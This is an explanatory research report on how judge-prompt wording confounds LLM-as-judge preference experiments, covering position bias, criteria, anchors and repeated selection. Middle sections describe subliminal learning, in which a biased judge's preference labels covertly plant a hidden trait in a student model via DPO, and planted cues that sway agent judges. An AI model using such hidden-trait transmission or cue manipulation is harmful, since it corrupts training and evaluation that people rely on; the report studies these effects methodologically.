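# Judge-prompt confounds in preference experiments: telling instructed preferences from uninstructed ones

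## What is a preference experiment with a judge, and what is the judge told?

A language-model judge is a large language model (LLM) that rates texts in place of a person. It receives a question, one or more answers and some instructions, and returns a score or a choice. Developers use such judges to rank chatbots and to supply rewards when they train new models. Researchers also use them to study preferences. They show a judge many pairs of texts, count how often it picks each kind, and report a preference, such as for longer answers or for bulleted lists over plain paragraphs. A person who rates texts under instructions is also a judge in this sense.

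Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, gave the practice its usual name and justification. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, collected answers from six chatbots, and had 58 people, mostly graduate students, vote on which answers were better. They then had OpenAI's GPT-4 judge the answers. When both judges picked a winner, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, and two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. The figures drop to 66% and 63% when the count includes ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict after the two answers swapped places. A model that agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other is an attractive substitute because people are slow and expensive.

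LLM judges are also cheap. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, report costs of $0.31 to $7.28 per thousand judgments for five LLM judges from 2026. These prices make very large studies possible. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, made 182.7 million judge calls on 50,013 pairs of answers, more than any human panel could have made.

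### From one comparison to a win rate

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a judge favours long answers. Length is then the trait, the property of a text for which the researcher is testing a preference. The experiment needs matched pairs, each made of two texts that differ in the trait and in as little else as possible. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, made 50 such pairs by having a model write a short answer (64 words on average) and an expanded version (178 words) that added elaboration but no new facts. In 16 pairs, however, the expanded version was shorter than the original, so Soumik scored each verdict by which text was actually longer. Lukassen and colleagues warn that a model that rewrites an answer in an emotional tone may also make it less clear. A judge that rejects the rewrite could then be reacting to either change.

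Next the researcher assembles the judge's input. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) write it as P = (I, Q, R₁, R₂), where I is an instruction, Q is a question, and R₁ and R₂ are two responses. To test for a bias, they typically replace R₂ with an altered version, g(R₂), keep everything else the same, and check whether the verdict changes. The judge prompt is I and Q together, which is everything the judge receives except the two responses. In the length experiment, R₁ is the short answer, R₂ is the long one, and the judge replies with the letter A or B.

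A single reply is weak evidence of a judge's preference, partly because of position bias, a tendency to pick the first text, or the second, regardless of content. Zheng and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan and chose the first, explaining that it was more detailed. When they swapped the answers, GPT-4 chose the other one, which was now first, and gave the same explanation.

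How much of this bias remains depends on the judge and on the pairs. Lukassen and colleagues found that swapping the answers changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts beyond chance for judges from 2026, compared with 37 and 21 for two judges from 2024. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measures the bias as how far the first slot's share of wins is from one half, and reports values from 0.002 to 0.192 across 21 judges. But in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) gave four somewhat older judges closely similar summaries and did not let them call a tie. Between 24% and 53% of the choices flipped with the order. Matched pairs are similar by design, so a preference experiment is probably closer to that situation than to comparing a good answer with a bad one.

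The standard remedy for order effects is to show every pair in both orders. In an invented example, a judge sees 100 matched pairs in both orders, for 200 verdicts. It picks the long answer 82 times out of 100 when that answer comes first and 46 times out of 100 when it comes second. The win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge picks the text that has the trait, is (82 + 46) / 200 = 64%. A researcher who had always put the long answer first would have reported 82%. With the orders balanced, a judge indifferent to length should pick the long answer about 50% of the time.

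Judges can also score texts one at a time. Zheng and colleagues ask for a rating from 1 to 10 in their single-answer prompt, and *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) uses a bare number from 0 to 100. A preference is then measured as a difference between average scores. Scoring needs fewer judgments when there are many systems to rank, since the number of pairings grows with the square of the number of systems (20 chatbots make 190 pairings). However, Zheng and colleagues note that single scores may miss small differences and may drift when the judge model changes, and Ye and colleagues add that context easily sways a score given without a reference answer. These weaknesses may hardly matter on ordinary material, since GPT-4's scores and pairwise choices agreed in 97% of first-turn MT-Bench comparisons where both produced a winner. They could matter a good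 deal on matched pairs, which is a reason to compare those directly.

### The parts of a judge prompt

Most judge prompts contain a role, the question, a list of criteria, an answer format and a rule about ties. Any of these parts can introduce a trait, and researchers can vary each part separately. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) uses eight versions of the judge prompt for Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark, combining two sets of criteria with two answer formats, each with and without a preamble.

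The role line is usually something like "impartial judge" or "expert evaluator", which is harmless enough. But if a researcher is testing whether the model prefers ornate prose, they hint at an answer by opening the prompt with "You are an award-winning poet".

The question is easier to overlook because the researcher may have taken it from a benchmark without thinking of it as an instruction. One MT-Bench item asks for an explanation of some economic indicators, then in its second turn asks for the same explanation "like I'm five". A judge that picks the plainer answer there has followed the question, so its choice doesn't show whether it would prefer plain answers without being asked for them.

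The most obvious way to instruct a judge's preferences is through the criteria in its prompt. Arena-Hard's default list includes the line "Concise means the response is clear and not verbose or excessive", so its judge has instructions to mark padding down. The MT-Bench prompt includes "level of detail" among its criteria, which tends to favor longer responses. That prompt is still in use, and *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reuses it almost word for word in its main experiment. Given the same matched pairs, the same judge could well produce different win rates for length under these two prompts.

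An answer format is sometimes purely technical, but it can also contain criteria for the judge to apply. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends a prompt that has the judge fill in a score from 1 to 5 for every criterion, including conciseness, before it names a winner. Deleting the list of criteria but keeping those score fields would remove very little of the instruction. Arena-Hard's prompt has the judge write its own answer first and later look for "missing important information" in the two answers, a step that presumably helps the longer one.

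Whether the judge may call a tie affects both its verdicts and how they are scored. A judge that is not allowed to call a tie has to pick an answer even when it finds no reason to prefer either, and Zarei and colleagues think that the order of the answers often determines the verdict in such cases. If ties are allowed, the researcher has to decide how to count them. Suppose (invented numbers again) that 200 comparisons yield 100 verdicts for the long answer, 60 for the short one and 40 ties. The long answer has won 50% of all comparisons, 62.5% of the decided ones, or 60% if each tie counts as half a win. Soumik instead reports a signed score, the share of verdicts for the trait minus the share against it, which here is 0.50 − 0.30 = +0.20. Doubling the win rate that counts ties as half-wins and subtracting one gives the same score.

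Offering a tie can shift the other verdicts. Zarei and colleagues gave the model DeepSeek-V3.1 an "Equal" option, which it used in only one of 1,200 pairs of calls, but the share of verdicts for the first-placed summary rose from 75.6% to 84.5%. They also moved the source article from above the summaries to below them, and found that in seven of eight settings judges tended to favour whichever summary was next to the article. Layout is therefore part of the judge prompt too, even though prompt writers wouldn't call it an instruction.

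### Detecting a trait, applying a standard, preferring

Three different questions use this same apparatus, and a prompt that suits one of them can ruin another.

A researcher may want a judge to determine whether a text has a particular trait. *Large Language Model Agent Personality and Response Appropriateness* (2025) had Google's Gemini classify a chatbot's replies as introvert or extrovert, using a prompt that gave it the role of an expert "in personality detection". Naming the trait is appropriate here because the judge could not classify the replies without knowing what to look for.

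Or the researcher may want to know which text better meets a stated standard. The judge prompt in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) presents one rubric item at a time, and one of its examples is "Is overly verbose". Whoever set that standard decided that verbosity is bad and wants the judge to apply that view, so here too the prompt names the trait on purpose.

The remaining question is which text the judge favours. Here the experiment studies how much weight the judge itself gives the trait, so a prompt that calls the trait a virtue gives the judge the answer in advance.

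Research on human raters makes a similar distinction. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls labelling "descriptive" when it collects annotators' own beliefs and "prescriptive" when annotators apply one belief set out in written guidelines. In the paper's experiment, three groups of 20 people labelled the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group was asked "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and agreed with one another 73.9% of the time on average. The second was asked "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with detailed guidelines, and agreed 93.7% of the time. The third was asked the same question as the second, but with only a short definition, and agreed 72.5% of the time. The higher agreement therefore came from the detailed guidelines, and the 93.7% is not evidence of what those 20 people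 personally find hateful.

LLM judges, too, can detect a trait without giving it much weight. Cao and colleagues had 21 of them pick overall winners and, in separate calls, decide which answer had more of each of 87 attributes. After excluding two judges with severe position bias, they found that pairs of judges who picked different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. In one case, about home workouts, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over the better answer. All 19 found one answer more specific, and all 18 whose verdicts on insight stayed the same when the answers were swapped found the other more insightful. Seven human raters showed the same pattern on 21 cases chosen because models disagreed about them, agreeing 92.8% of the time on attributes and 57.6% on winners. Agreement was lower on some attributes, such as factual accuracy, where judges who disagreed about the winner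 agreed only 64.2% of the time.

Cao and colleagues put the distinction into a formula:

Pr(judge picks A) ≈ σ(b + w · d)

Here d lists how the two answers compare on each attribute, w holds the weight of each attribute in the choice, b is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. The weights describe a judge's behaviour and need not correspond to anything inside the model. A detection prompt measures d, while a preference experiment is meant to estimate one entry of w, the weight on the trait being studied. An instruction to reward the trait is meant to set that weight.

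Estimating w from whatever pairs are available is risky. *VibeCheck* (2024) scores which answer shows more of a trait and relates this to users' choices. It cautions that an answer may seem engaging because it is accurate, in which case users may have picked it for its accuracy. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) presents a similar tool and tests both on the same thousand comparisons by human experts. The *Feedback Forensics* measure linked the experts' choices to verbosity (+0.23, where zero means no link), while the *VibeCheck* measure was almost exactly zero. Matched pairs avoid much of this problem.

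Common advice on writing judge prompts mostly assumes that the judge is applying a standard. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* gives "Is Response A or Response B better? Just say A or B." as an example of a bad prompt because it defines no criteria. That is a fair criticism of a grading prompt, but the missing criteria are an advantage when measuring a preference. A better starting point for measuring preferences is something like the baseline in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), where the judge gets only the user's instruction and the two responses.

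### Two causes of one win rate

A confound is a second cause that could produce the same result as the cause under study. Zarei and colleagues wanted to compare summaries on their quality, but differences in length looked like differences in quality. In their first drafts, the longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons. When they held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, the figure fell to 57%. Lukassen and colleagues found another confound in the test data of Ye and colleagues. The better answer always came first, so a judge that habitually picked the first answer would have looked accurate.

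In a preference experiment, the judge prompt itself can be the second cause. This report uses "instructed preference" as a working label for the part of a win rate that is due to the prompt asking for the trait, and "emergent preference" for a preference that appears when nothing in the judge prompt asks for it. Neither is an established term. In an invented example, a judge told to reward vivid language picks the ornate text in 80% of matched pairs, and the same judge picks it in 58% when the prompt doesn't mention style. The 8 points above an even split are emergent preference, and the other 22 are instructed preference.

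A researcher who ran only the first of those prompts would get the 80% but could not tell how much of it came from the judge's own preference and how much from the instruction. The judge might like ornate prose, or it might be indifferent to it, or even mildly dislike it, and have followed the prompt. Studies of people have a similar problem with demand characteristics, which are cues that let participants infer what the experimenter expects and act on it. The problem is, if anything, worse with LLMs, because developers train them to follow instructions. Better matching, balanced orders and a larger sample do not help, because every comparison includes the same instruction.

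## How does telling a judge to reward a trait create a measured preference?

Suppose a judge chooses between the texts in many matched pairs, with the order balanced, and let p be the probability that it picks the text with the trait. The log-odds of that choice, log(p / (1 − p)), are zero at an even split, positive when the judge favors the trait and negative when it favors the trait's absence. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) uses the same quantity as its general measure of preference between two texts. The older Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which each text has its own score and the log-odds are the difference between the two scores.

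In a preference experiment, the log-odds can be split into two parts:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + g · I

Here b is the emergent preference, g is the effect of the instruction to reward the trait, and I is 1 if the judge prompt includes that instruction and 0 if it doesn't. (This b corresponds to w in Cao and colleagues' formula, the weight a judge gives the trait, when there is no instruction. It is not the constant in their formula.) The invented judge of ornate prose picked the ornate text 58% of the time without the instruction and 80% with it, so b = 0.32, b + g = 1.39, and g = 1.06.

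Log-odds are more convenient than percentage points because the same instruction moves different judges by different numbers of points. A g of 1.06 raises one judge's rate of picking the trait from 50% to 74%, but raises another's from 90% to only 96%. Measured in points, the instruction would seem to affect the second judge much less.

### Why one prompt cannot separate the two parts

If every comparison includes the instruction, I is always 1 and the data depend only on the sum b + g. A win rate of 85% means that the sum is 1.73. Very different judges fit that number, as these three invented ones do:

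| Judge | b | g | Win rate with the instruction | Win rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no taste for the trait and obeys | 0 | 1.73 | 85% | 50% |
| Has the taste and ignores the instruction | 1.73 | 0 | 85% | 85% |
| Dislikes the trait and obeys strongly | −0.85 | 2.58 | 85% | 30% |

A larger sample only makes the estimate of the sum more precise, with a standard error of about 0.09 for 1,000 independent comparisons and about 0.009 for 100,000. A run without the instruction distinguishes the three judges.

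The equation is a simplification because it assumes the two prompts differ only in the instruction, and other small differences in wording can matter. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two judge prompts that meant the same thing, on ten questions with 20 trials each, and the majority verdict changed on several. It concludes that "the judge" in such a study is a model together with a prompt, which means a win rate describes the combination.

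There is some evidence that both terms affect real judges' choices. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) gave Qwen3 models explicit criteria, some favouring the response most people preferred and others favouring the less popular one. The judges could apply both kinds, but they were consistently less accurate when the criterion went against the majority's preference. The equation predicts this gap if b favours the popular response, because b then adds to the instruction's effect when the criterion favours that response and reduces it when the criterion favours the other. The paper also attributes the gap to training that instilled majority preferences. However, criteria that favour an unpopular response might also be harder to apply, which would produce a similar gap.

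### How a trait gets into the prompt

A judge prompt can include a trait openly or almost invisibly. The most open way is a direct instruction, such as "choose the more original essay". This kind of instruction probably misleads the fewest people, since anyone who reads the prompt can see why original essays won.

An instruction to reward a trait is less obvious in a list of criteria, because the trait is one item among several and the list looks like a plain description of quality. The pairwise prompt that Zheng and colleagues wrote for MT-Bench lists "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail". Depth and level of detail both tend to favour longer answers, but the prompt also includes the instruction "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation." In a study of length, g is therefore the sum of a push toward long answers and a push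 away from them, and the wording doesn't show which is larger. Their prompt for scoring a single answer has the same six criteria but no warning about length. If a judge favoured long answers more when scoring than when comparing, that omission could account for the entire difference.

Zheng and colleagues tested for a bias toward length with 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, then put the reworded items in front of the originals, so that five items became ten. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded answer in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 8.7%. In a printed example about molecular biology, GPT-3.5 justified its choice by calling the padded answer "more detailed", and Claude-v1 called it "more in-depth and detailed". The prompt names detail and depth as criteria, so the two judges may have been following an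 instruction to reward detail and mistaking repetition for it. But a judge that preferred long answers would probably give the same reasons, because the prompt supplies those words. GPT-4's low figure is also ambiguous, since it may have had no preference for padding or may have followed the prompt's sentence about length.

A result near zero is ambiguous in the same way. *Reliability without Validity* reports that the correlation between length difference and verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 of its judges on MT-Bench, and contrasts this with the large length effects in work from 2023. All of the judges used the same rubric. A judge whose preference for length was cancelled by an instruction would produce the same correlation as a judge with no length preference. Soumik used purpose-made pairs and found that most judges still leaned toward the longer answer, while only Claude Sonnet 4 leaned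 toward the shorter.

Anchors, which describe what a score on the scale means, are easier to miss than criteria. Prompt writers add them because a bare 8 out of 10 means little, and the description can name a trait. *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific* (Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts for marking undergraduate psychology essays, including one that described work at 70 and above as showing "critical analysis and original insight".

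The blogger Philosophy Bear, in *I've Solved Content Discovery!*, used an anchor of this kind to score entries from a review contest on the blog Astral Codex Ten. The judges were Haiku and Opus, a smaller and a larger model from Anthropic's Claude family. Each of 57 essays went through ten paired matches, five in each position, and the average of the two models' rankings correlated at 0.76 with the ranking by the blog's readers. The prompt listed no criteria, but it reserved scores of 8 and above for "essays that genuinely surprised you".

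Another blogger, jonasmoman, in *What is good writing?*, liked the prompt because it left good writing undefined, but suspected that the line about surprise "probably results in overvaluing novelty". Nobody has tested this. Philosophy Bear never ran the contest prompt without the line, and jonasmoman reused the prompt unchanged. The closest thing to a test is Philosophy Bear's check of whether scores rose with the significance and surprisingness of an essay's claim. Both the models' and the human readers' scores rose a little. Since the readers weren't given the line, this is evidence against a large effect, but only weak evidence, because without the line the models might have given lower scores to essays with more significant and surprising claims.

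The same line complicates a comparison between the two models. Opus ranked essays with an unusual form higher than Haiku did, and the gap in their rankings correlated with formal risk at 0.45. Philosophy Bear suggests that Opus may understand formal play better, may be harder to surprise and so reward novelty more when it finds it, or may have had different training. Opus may also have given more weight than Haiku did to the instruction to reward surprise. That would be a difference in g, which the experiment can't distinguish from a difference in b.

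A persona introduces a trait by describing the judge, without saying what should win. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, told a judge that it loved cats and thought about them all the time. Describing an audience may work similarly. Philosophy Bear also had Opus predict how readers of Astral Codex Ten would vote, using a prompt that described them as "rationalist-adjacent". Opus's scores then correlated at about 0.35 with how stereotypically masculine an essay's content was. Opus had shown no such preference detectable in 57 essays under the contest prompt, and the readers' own ranking showed none either. The new prompt didn't mention gender, so the trait seems to have come from how the model pictured the audience. However, the prompt also had Opus reason before scoring, and Philosophy Bear describes the gender analysis as very preliminary.

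Loaded questions are perhaps the hardest to notice. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) has one prompt that asks only for "the higher quality response" and another that has the judge answer five questions first, including which response "provides more depth and comprehensive coverage". The questions are meant to reduce a judge's bias toward its own writing, and may well do so, but in a study of length, the question about coverage would be an instruction.

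An instruction's prominence in a prompt is a poor guide to the strength of its effect. Corsi and colleagues had three models mark 153 essays under 27 prompts each, varying the detail of the criteria, the information about typical marks and the scoring method. For Gemini 3 Flash, the criteria explained 57% of the variation in error between prompts. For GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the criteria explained no significant share, and the scoring method explained the most (35% and 32%). Error here means distance from human marks, so these results are only indirect evidence about preferences for a trait, and the estimates have wide margins. Still, they don't support ranking the parts of a prompt by strength in the same order for every model.

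*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested how planted cues affect judges that inspect the work of AI agents. Cues asserting that a category was present changed the verdicts far more than cues asking the judge to check for it, and the effect was largest when the cue was attributed to a domain expert. If judges of prose react similarly, a prompt that assumes originality is valuable could influence them more than an order to reward it.

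### Measuring the instruction by subtraction

A researcher can measure g by running the same pairs with and without the instruction. The log-odds are b + g with the instruction and b without it, so their difference is g. Work on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a hidden trait from data that seem unrelated to it, uses a similar subtraction.

Magistrali and colleagues wanted to know whether a biased judge could pass its bias to another model through its choices alone. They had a student model, Qwen 2.5 7B, write five continuations of each of many number sequences. A separate copy of the same model acted as the judge. In the main experiment the judge gave no verdict in words. The researchers calculated how probable it found each continuation under two system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. The neutral one was "You are a helpful assistant."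 The biased one was the declaration of love for cats, or for another target animal. Their score for a continuation is

Δs = s(biased) − s(neutral), with s(σ) = Σₖ log P(tₖ | t₁, …, tₖ₋₁, σ, x)

where σ is the system prompt, x is the request, and t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens, the small units in which a model reads and writes text. Whatever makes a continuation likely under both prompts cancels out. What remains is how much more likely it becomes when the judge model has the biased instruction.

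The subtraction can reverse a ranking. In an invented example, text A has a log-probability of −40 under the biased prompt and −43 under the neutral one, while text B has −38 and −38.5. B is more probable under both prompts, but the instruction raised A's log-probability by 3 and B's by only 0.5, so A has the higher score.

For a pair of texts, the equivalent is logit-linear selection, a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues that *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes. With y⁺ and y⁻ for the two texts and s for the system prompt, it calculates

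w = [log P(y⁺ | x, s) − log P(y⁻ | x, s)] − [log P(y⁺ | x) − log P(y⁻ | x)]

The first bracket corresponds to b + g and the second to b, so w corresponds to g. If A is y⁺, B is y⁻, and the neutral prompt is used in place of no prompt, then w = −2 − (−4.5) = 2.5. The instruction moved the log-odds by 2.5 toward A, although the judge still favored B.

To test whether the score had captured the instruction, Magistrali and colleagues trained students on pairs made from the highest- and lowest-scoring continuations. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the chosen text over the rejected one. The continuations were numbers and contained nothing about animals, but in the cat condition the student's measured preference for cats rose by 5.47 relative to a control student whose training pairs came from neutral scores alone. It fell by 7.87 when the researchers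 reversed the labels. The pattern was similar for lions (+9.51 and −3.73), but there was almost no change for pandas (+0.29 and −1.07). The reversal is the most persuasive result, because an accident of the training procedure would be unlikely to change sign with the labels.

A single neutral prompt has quirks of its own, and the subtraction counts them as part of the instruction's effect. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, reduce this problem by averaging over K neutral prompts:

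G = log P(r | biased prompt, x) − (1/K) Σₖ log P(r | neutral prompt k, x)

Here r is the response. They also divide G by the length of r when they compare responses of different lengths, because a sum over more tokens tends to be larger.

They also prove that G is positive on average for responses that the scoring model itself wrote under the biased prompt. Consider matched pairs in which one model writes the ornate texts under an instruction to be ornate and the plain texts under a neutral prompt. If the same model then scores them under the same two prompts, the way the pairs were made guarantees that the instruction will, on average, favour the ornate texts.

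These scores measure how readily a model would write a text, which may not match how it votes. Magistrali and colleagues also showed the judge two continuations and asked which better reflected its "inner preferences". With the bias only in the system prompt, students trained on these choices should have favoured the target animal more than students trained on the reversed choices. They did so on 0% of test questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. To measure how an instruction affects win rates, a researcher therefore has to subtract results based on verdicts.

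### How repeated selection makes a fixed preference look like a growing one

Many systems copy or rewrite the winners a judge picks, then judge again. An instruction to reward a trait therefore influences the choices in every round.

In an invented example, half of a large pool of texts has the trait. A researcher draws random pairs, has the judge pick a winner from each, and fills the next pool with copies of the winners. The judge picks the trait text in 85% of mixed pairs, those in which only one text has the trait. If x is the share of texts with the trait, the share in the next round is

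x² + 2x(1 − x) · 0.85

The first term covers pairs in which both texts have the trait, so that a trait text must win. The second covers mixed pairs.

| Round | Share with the trait before | Mixed pairs | Judge's win rate for the trait in mixed pairs | Share with the trait after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 85% | 67.5% |
| 2 | 67.5% | 43.9% | 85% | 82.9% |
| 3 | 82.9% | 28.4% | 85% | 92.8% |

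Someone who recorded only how often the winner had the trait would see 67.5%, then 82.9%, then 92.8% over three rounds, and could easily report a growing preference for it. But the judge doesn't change between rounds, and its entire 85% win rate for the trait may come from following the instruction. The final share also depends heavily on the number of rounds. A judge with a win rate of 58% would need ten rounds to pass the 82.9% that this one reaches in two.

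The trend may be less smooth when each round includes new training. Magistrali and colleagues ran a second round in which the trained students wrote new sequences for the judge. With supervised fine-tuning, which trains a student on the preferred texts only, the gap between students with normal and reversed labels grew for all three animals, from 2.26 to 3.72 for lions. With DPO, the gap shrank for all three, from 13.24 to 9.58 for lions. The paper's abstract mentions only the increase.

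Selection can substantially change a population's behavior without changing the underlying model. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) simulated markets with groups of 20 agents that all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. The agents answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds, and altered copies of profitable agents replaced the bankrupt ones. When wrong answers cost money, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. When each token of output cost money instead, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. The agents never learned the payment rule and got no feedback. When a judge replaces the market, the instruction in the judge prompt determines which traits are rewarded, as the payment rule did here.

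Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a condition without selection, removing agents at random. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs, the change wasn't statistically significant, but they could not rule out that rewriting by itself pushed the prompts toward more careful answers. An experiment that has a model rewrite winning texts needs a similar run with randomly chosen winners, because rewriting alone could add the trait.

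The fall in accuracy raises another difficulty. The market charged only for tokens, but agents that used fewer tokens also made more mistakes (the correlation between tokens and accuracy was 0.82). A judge prompt could have a similar side effect. If surprising essays also tend to have odd formats, an instruction to reward surprise will fill the pool with odd formats, and a researcher who sees that the prompt doesn't mention format may mistake the odd formats for an emergent preference.

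## How far do a judge's instructions move its verdicts?

Several groups have given LLM judges the same texts under different prompts, mostly to test how reliable the judges are. Some added or deleted criteria, some reversed the question, and others only replaced a few words with synonyms. The results range from almost no change to different verdicts on more than half of the pairs.

### Adding criteria

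Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024) asked in *Evaluating the Evaluator* whether LLM judges follow their instructions or simply favour texts that resemble their training data. The judges scored texts from eight datasets, including news summaries, stories and solutions to reasoning problems. One prompt asked only for a quality score from 1 to 5. Another also named a criterion, such as "Logicality", and the most detailed one defined the criterion and described what each score meant. As a comparison without instructions, the researchers used perplexity, which is low when a text is predictable to a model. They calculated how closely each set of scores correlated with human ratings.

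Defining the criterion in the prompt made almost no difference for GPT-4 Turbo, the best judge of the time. Its correlation with human judgments rose from 0.414 to 0.468 when the prompt named the criterion, and to 0.469 when the prompt also defined it. The smaller Llama 3 8B gained more from the definition (0.294 to 0.352), while Phi-3 did worse with it (0.367 to 0.334). For Mistral, perplexity alone correlated better with human judgments (0.324) than the scores from any of the three prompts.

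The criteria behind these averages differed widely. For fluency, the correlation stayed at about 0.31 under every prompt. On a dataset of stories with less common criteria, such as relatedness, it rose from 0.193 to 0.273 and then to 0.340. It rose more for harmlessness, from 0.486 to 0.928, but perplexity's correlation for the same criterion was 1.000, which suggests that the sample was very small.

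Agreement with people is a limited measure of how far instructions move a judge, because an instruction that raised every score by one point would leave the correlation unchanged. Still, the results suggest that shortening an instruction may not weaken it much. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people nearly as closely when given only the criterion's name as when given the full definition, so a prompt that drops the definition of "originality" but keeps the word may be almost as strong an instruction.

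### Rewriting the question about novelty

*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger effects with much stronger judges. The researchers collected research ideas from abstracts submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. One idea in each pair came from a highly rated submission whose originality most reviewers had praised and none had disputed. In one set of 154 pairs, the other idea came from a poorly rated submission that reviewers had called unoriginal. In a second set of 154, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the other idea in a single attempt, given only the research area. Six judges each compared every pair six times, three times in each order, and the majority verdict counted.

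The researchers assumed that the generated ideas were less novel than the human ones. To check this, a computer science professor compared 30 pairs without knowing who had written each idea. The professor picked the human idea every time, including in the 25 pairs that Claude Opus 4.6 had got wrong. The effect of a prompt can be measured without knowing which idea is more novel, because any change in the human idea's win rate comes from the prompt.

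The longest prompt defined novelty as a new approach, a non-trivial synthesis of existing ones, or an extension to a new problem. It also had warnings, including one against crediting pipelines that string common methods together. The table gives the human idea's win rate against generated ideas as a percentage, counting each tie as half a win.

| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
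|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition and warnings | 80.5 | 77.3 | 66.6 | 88.0 | 72.1 | 57.1 |
| Definition only | 70.1 | 68.5 | 57.1 | 83.1 | 58.8 | 44.5 |
| Neither | 81.2 | 77.3 | 61.7 | 86.0 | 69.5 | 52.3 |
| "Reviewers judged one novel and the other not. Which?" (paraphrased) | 94.8 | 84.4 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 95.5 | 66.2 |
| "Which is novel?" (paraphrased) | 45.8 | 78.2 | 60.1 | 86.0 | 77.0 | 44.5 |
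| "Reviewers judged one more novel. Which?" (paraphrased) | 62.7 | 62.0 | 54.9 | 86.7 | 71.8 | 44.2 |

Deleting the warnings lowered the human idea's win rate for all six judges, by 5 to 13 points. Deleting the definition as well reversed much of that drop. A likely explanation is that the definition rewards synthesis and extension, which are common in generated ideas, and the warnings limit that reward. Removing instructions therefore doesn't always make a prompt more neutral, because the deleted instructions may have been offsetting the effect of those that remain.

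The largest effect came from telling GPT-5.4 that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not. With that sentence in the prompt, it picked the human idea 94.8% of the time, compared with 45.8% without it, and its verdict differed on 55.8% of the pairs. The difference is 3.1 in log-odds, about three times the effect of the invented instruction to reward vivid language. The same sentence changed GPT-5.2's rate by only 6 percentage points.

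Both prompts ask for the novel idea, so naming the trait can't explain the gap. The sentence about reviewers may have changed the question to which idea came from a paper that people had reviewed. That would explain why, with that sentence, Opus 4.6 picked the human idea in all 154 pairs that included a generated idea, but picked the praised idea in only 84.1% of pairs where people had written both. It would also explain why the gain disappeared when the prompt said that reviewers had found one idea "more novel", which implies that they had read both. Sternlicht and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

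To test whether the judges were reacting to writing style, they had Opus 4.6 turn every idea into a plan with two parts, a purpose and a mechanism, and then repeated the three short prompts. The shifts kept their direction, and some grew. With ties now counted as failures, GPT-5.4 picked the human idea in 90.3% of pairs when the prompt mentioned reviewers' verdicts and in 22.1% when it only asked which idea was novel. Surface style is therefore an unlikely cause of the shifts, although the content of a plan could still reveal that a model had thought of it.

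In another test, the judges compared ideas from two models of the same family, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. As a judge, Sonnet 4.5 preferred the Opus 4.5 ideas in 38.3% of pairs under the longest prompt, and in 66.9% when asked which idea reviewers had found novel. A researcher with only the second result could have reported a clear preference for the stronger model's ideas.

### Reversing the criterion, the question or the scale

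If a judge obeys its instructions, reversing a criterion should reverse the verdict. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that gave pass-or-fail verdicts on answers to health questions. They kept each answer the same and replaced the criterion with its opposite. The verdict changed for only 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of another's.

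That result suggests the prompt has little effect on the judge's verdicts, but the judge may also be poor at identifying whether an answer meets a criterion. When the researchers kept the criterion fixed and swapped an answer meant to satisfy it for one meant to violate it, the verdict changed in only 37.7% of 493 cases. A judge with that weakness is unlikely to apply a reversed criterion correctly. Some of the failures may also come from the materials, since another small model wrote the reversed criteria and the paired answers, though people checked their quality.

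In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept the standard the same but reversed the question. They asked 14 judges whether a text was toxic and, separately, whether it was non-toxic. They used similar pairs of questions for truthfulness, grammar and whether a response would help someone do something prohibited. A consistent judge answers yes to one question in each pair and no to the other.

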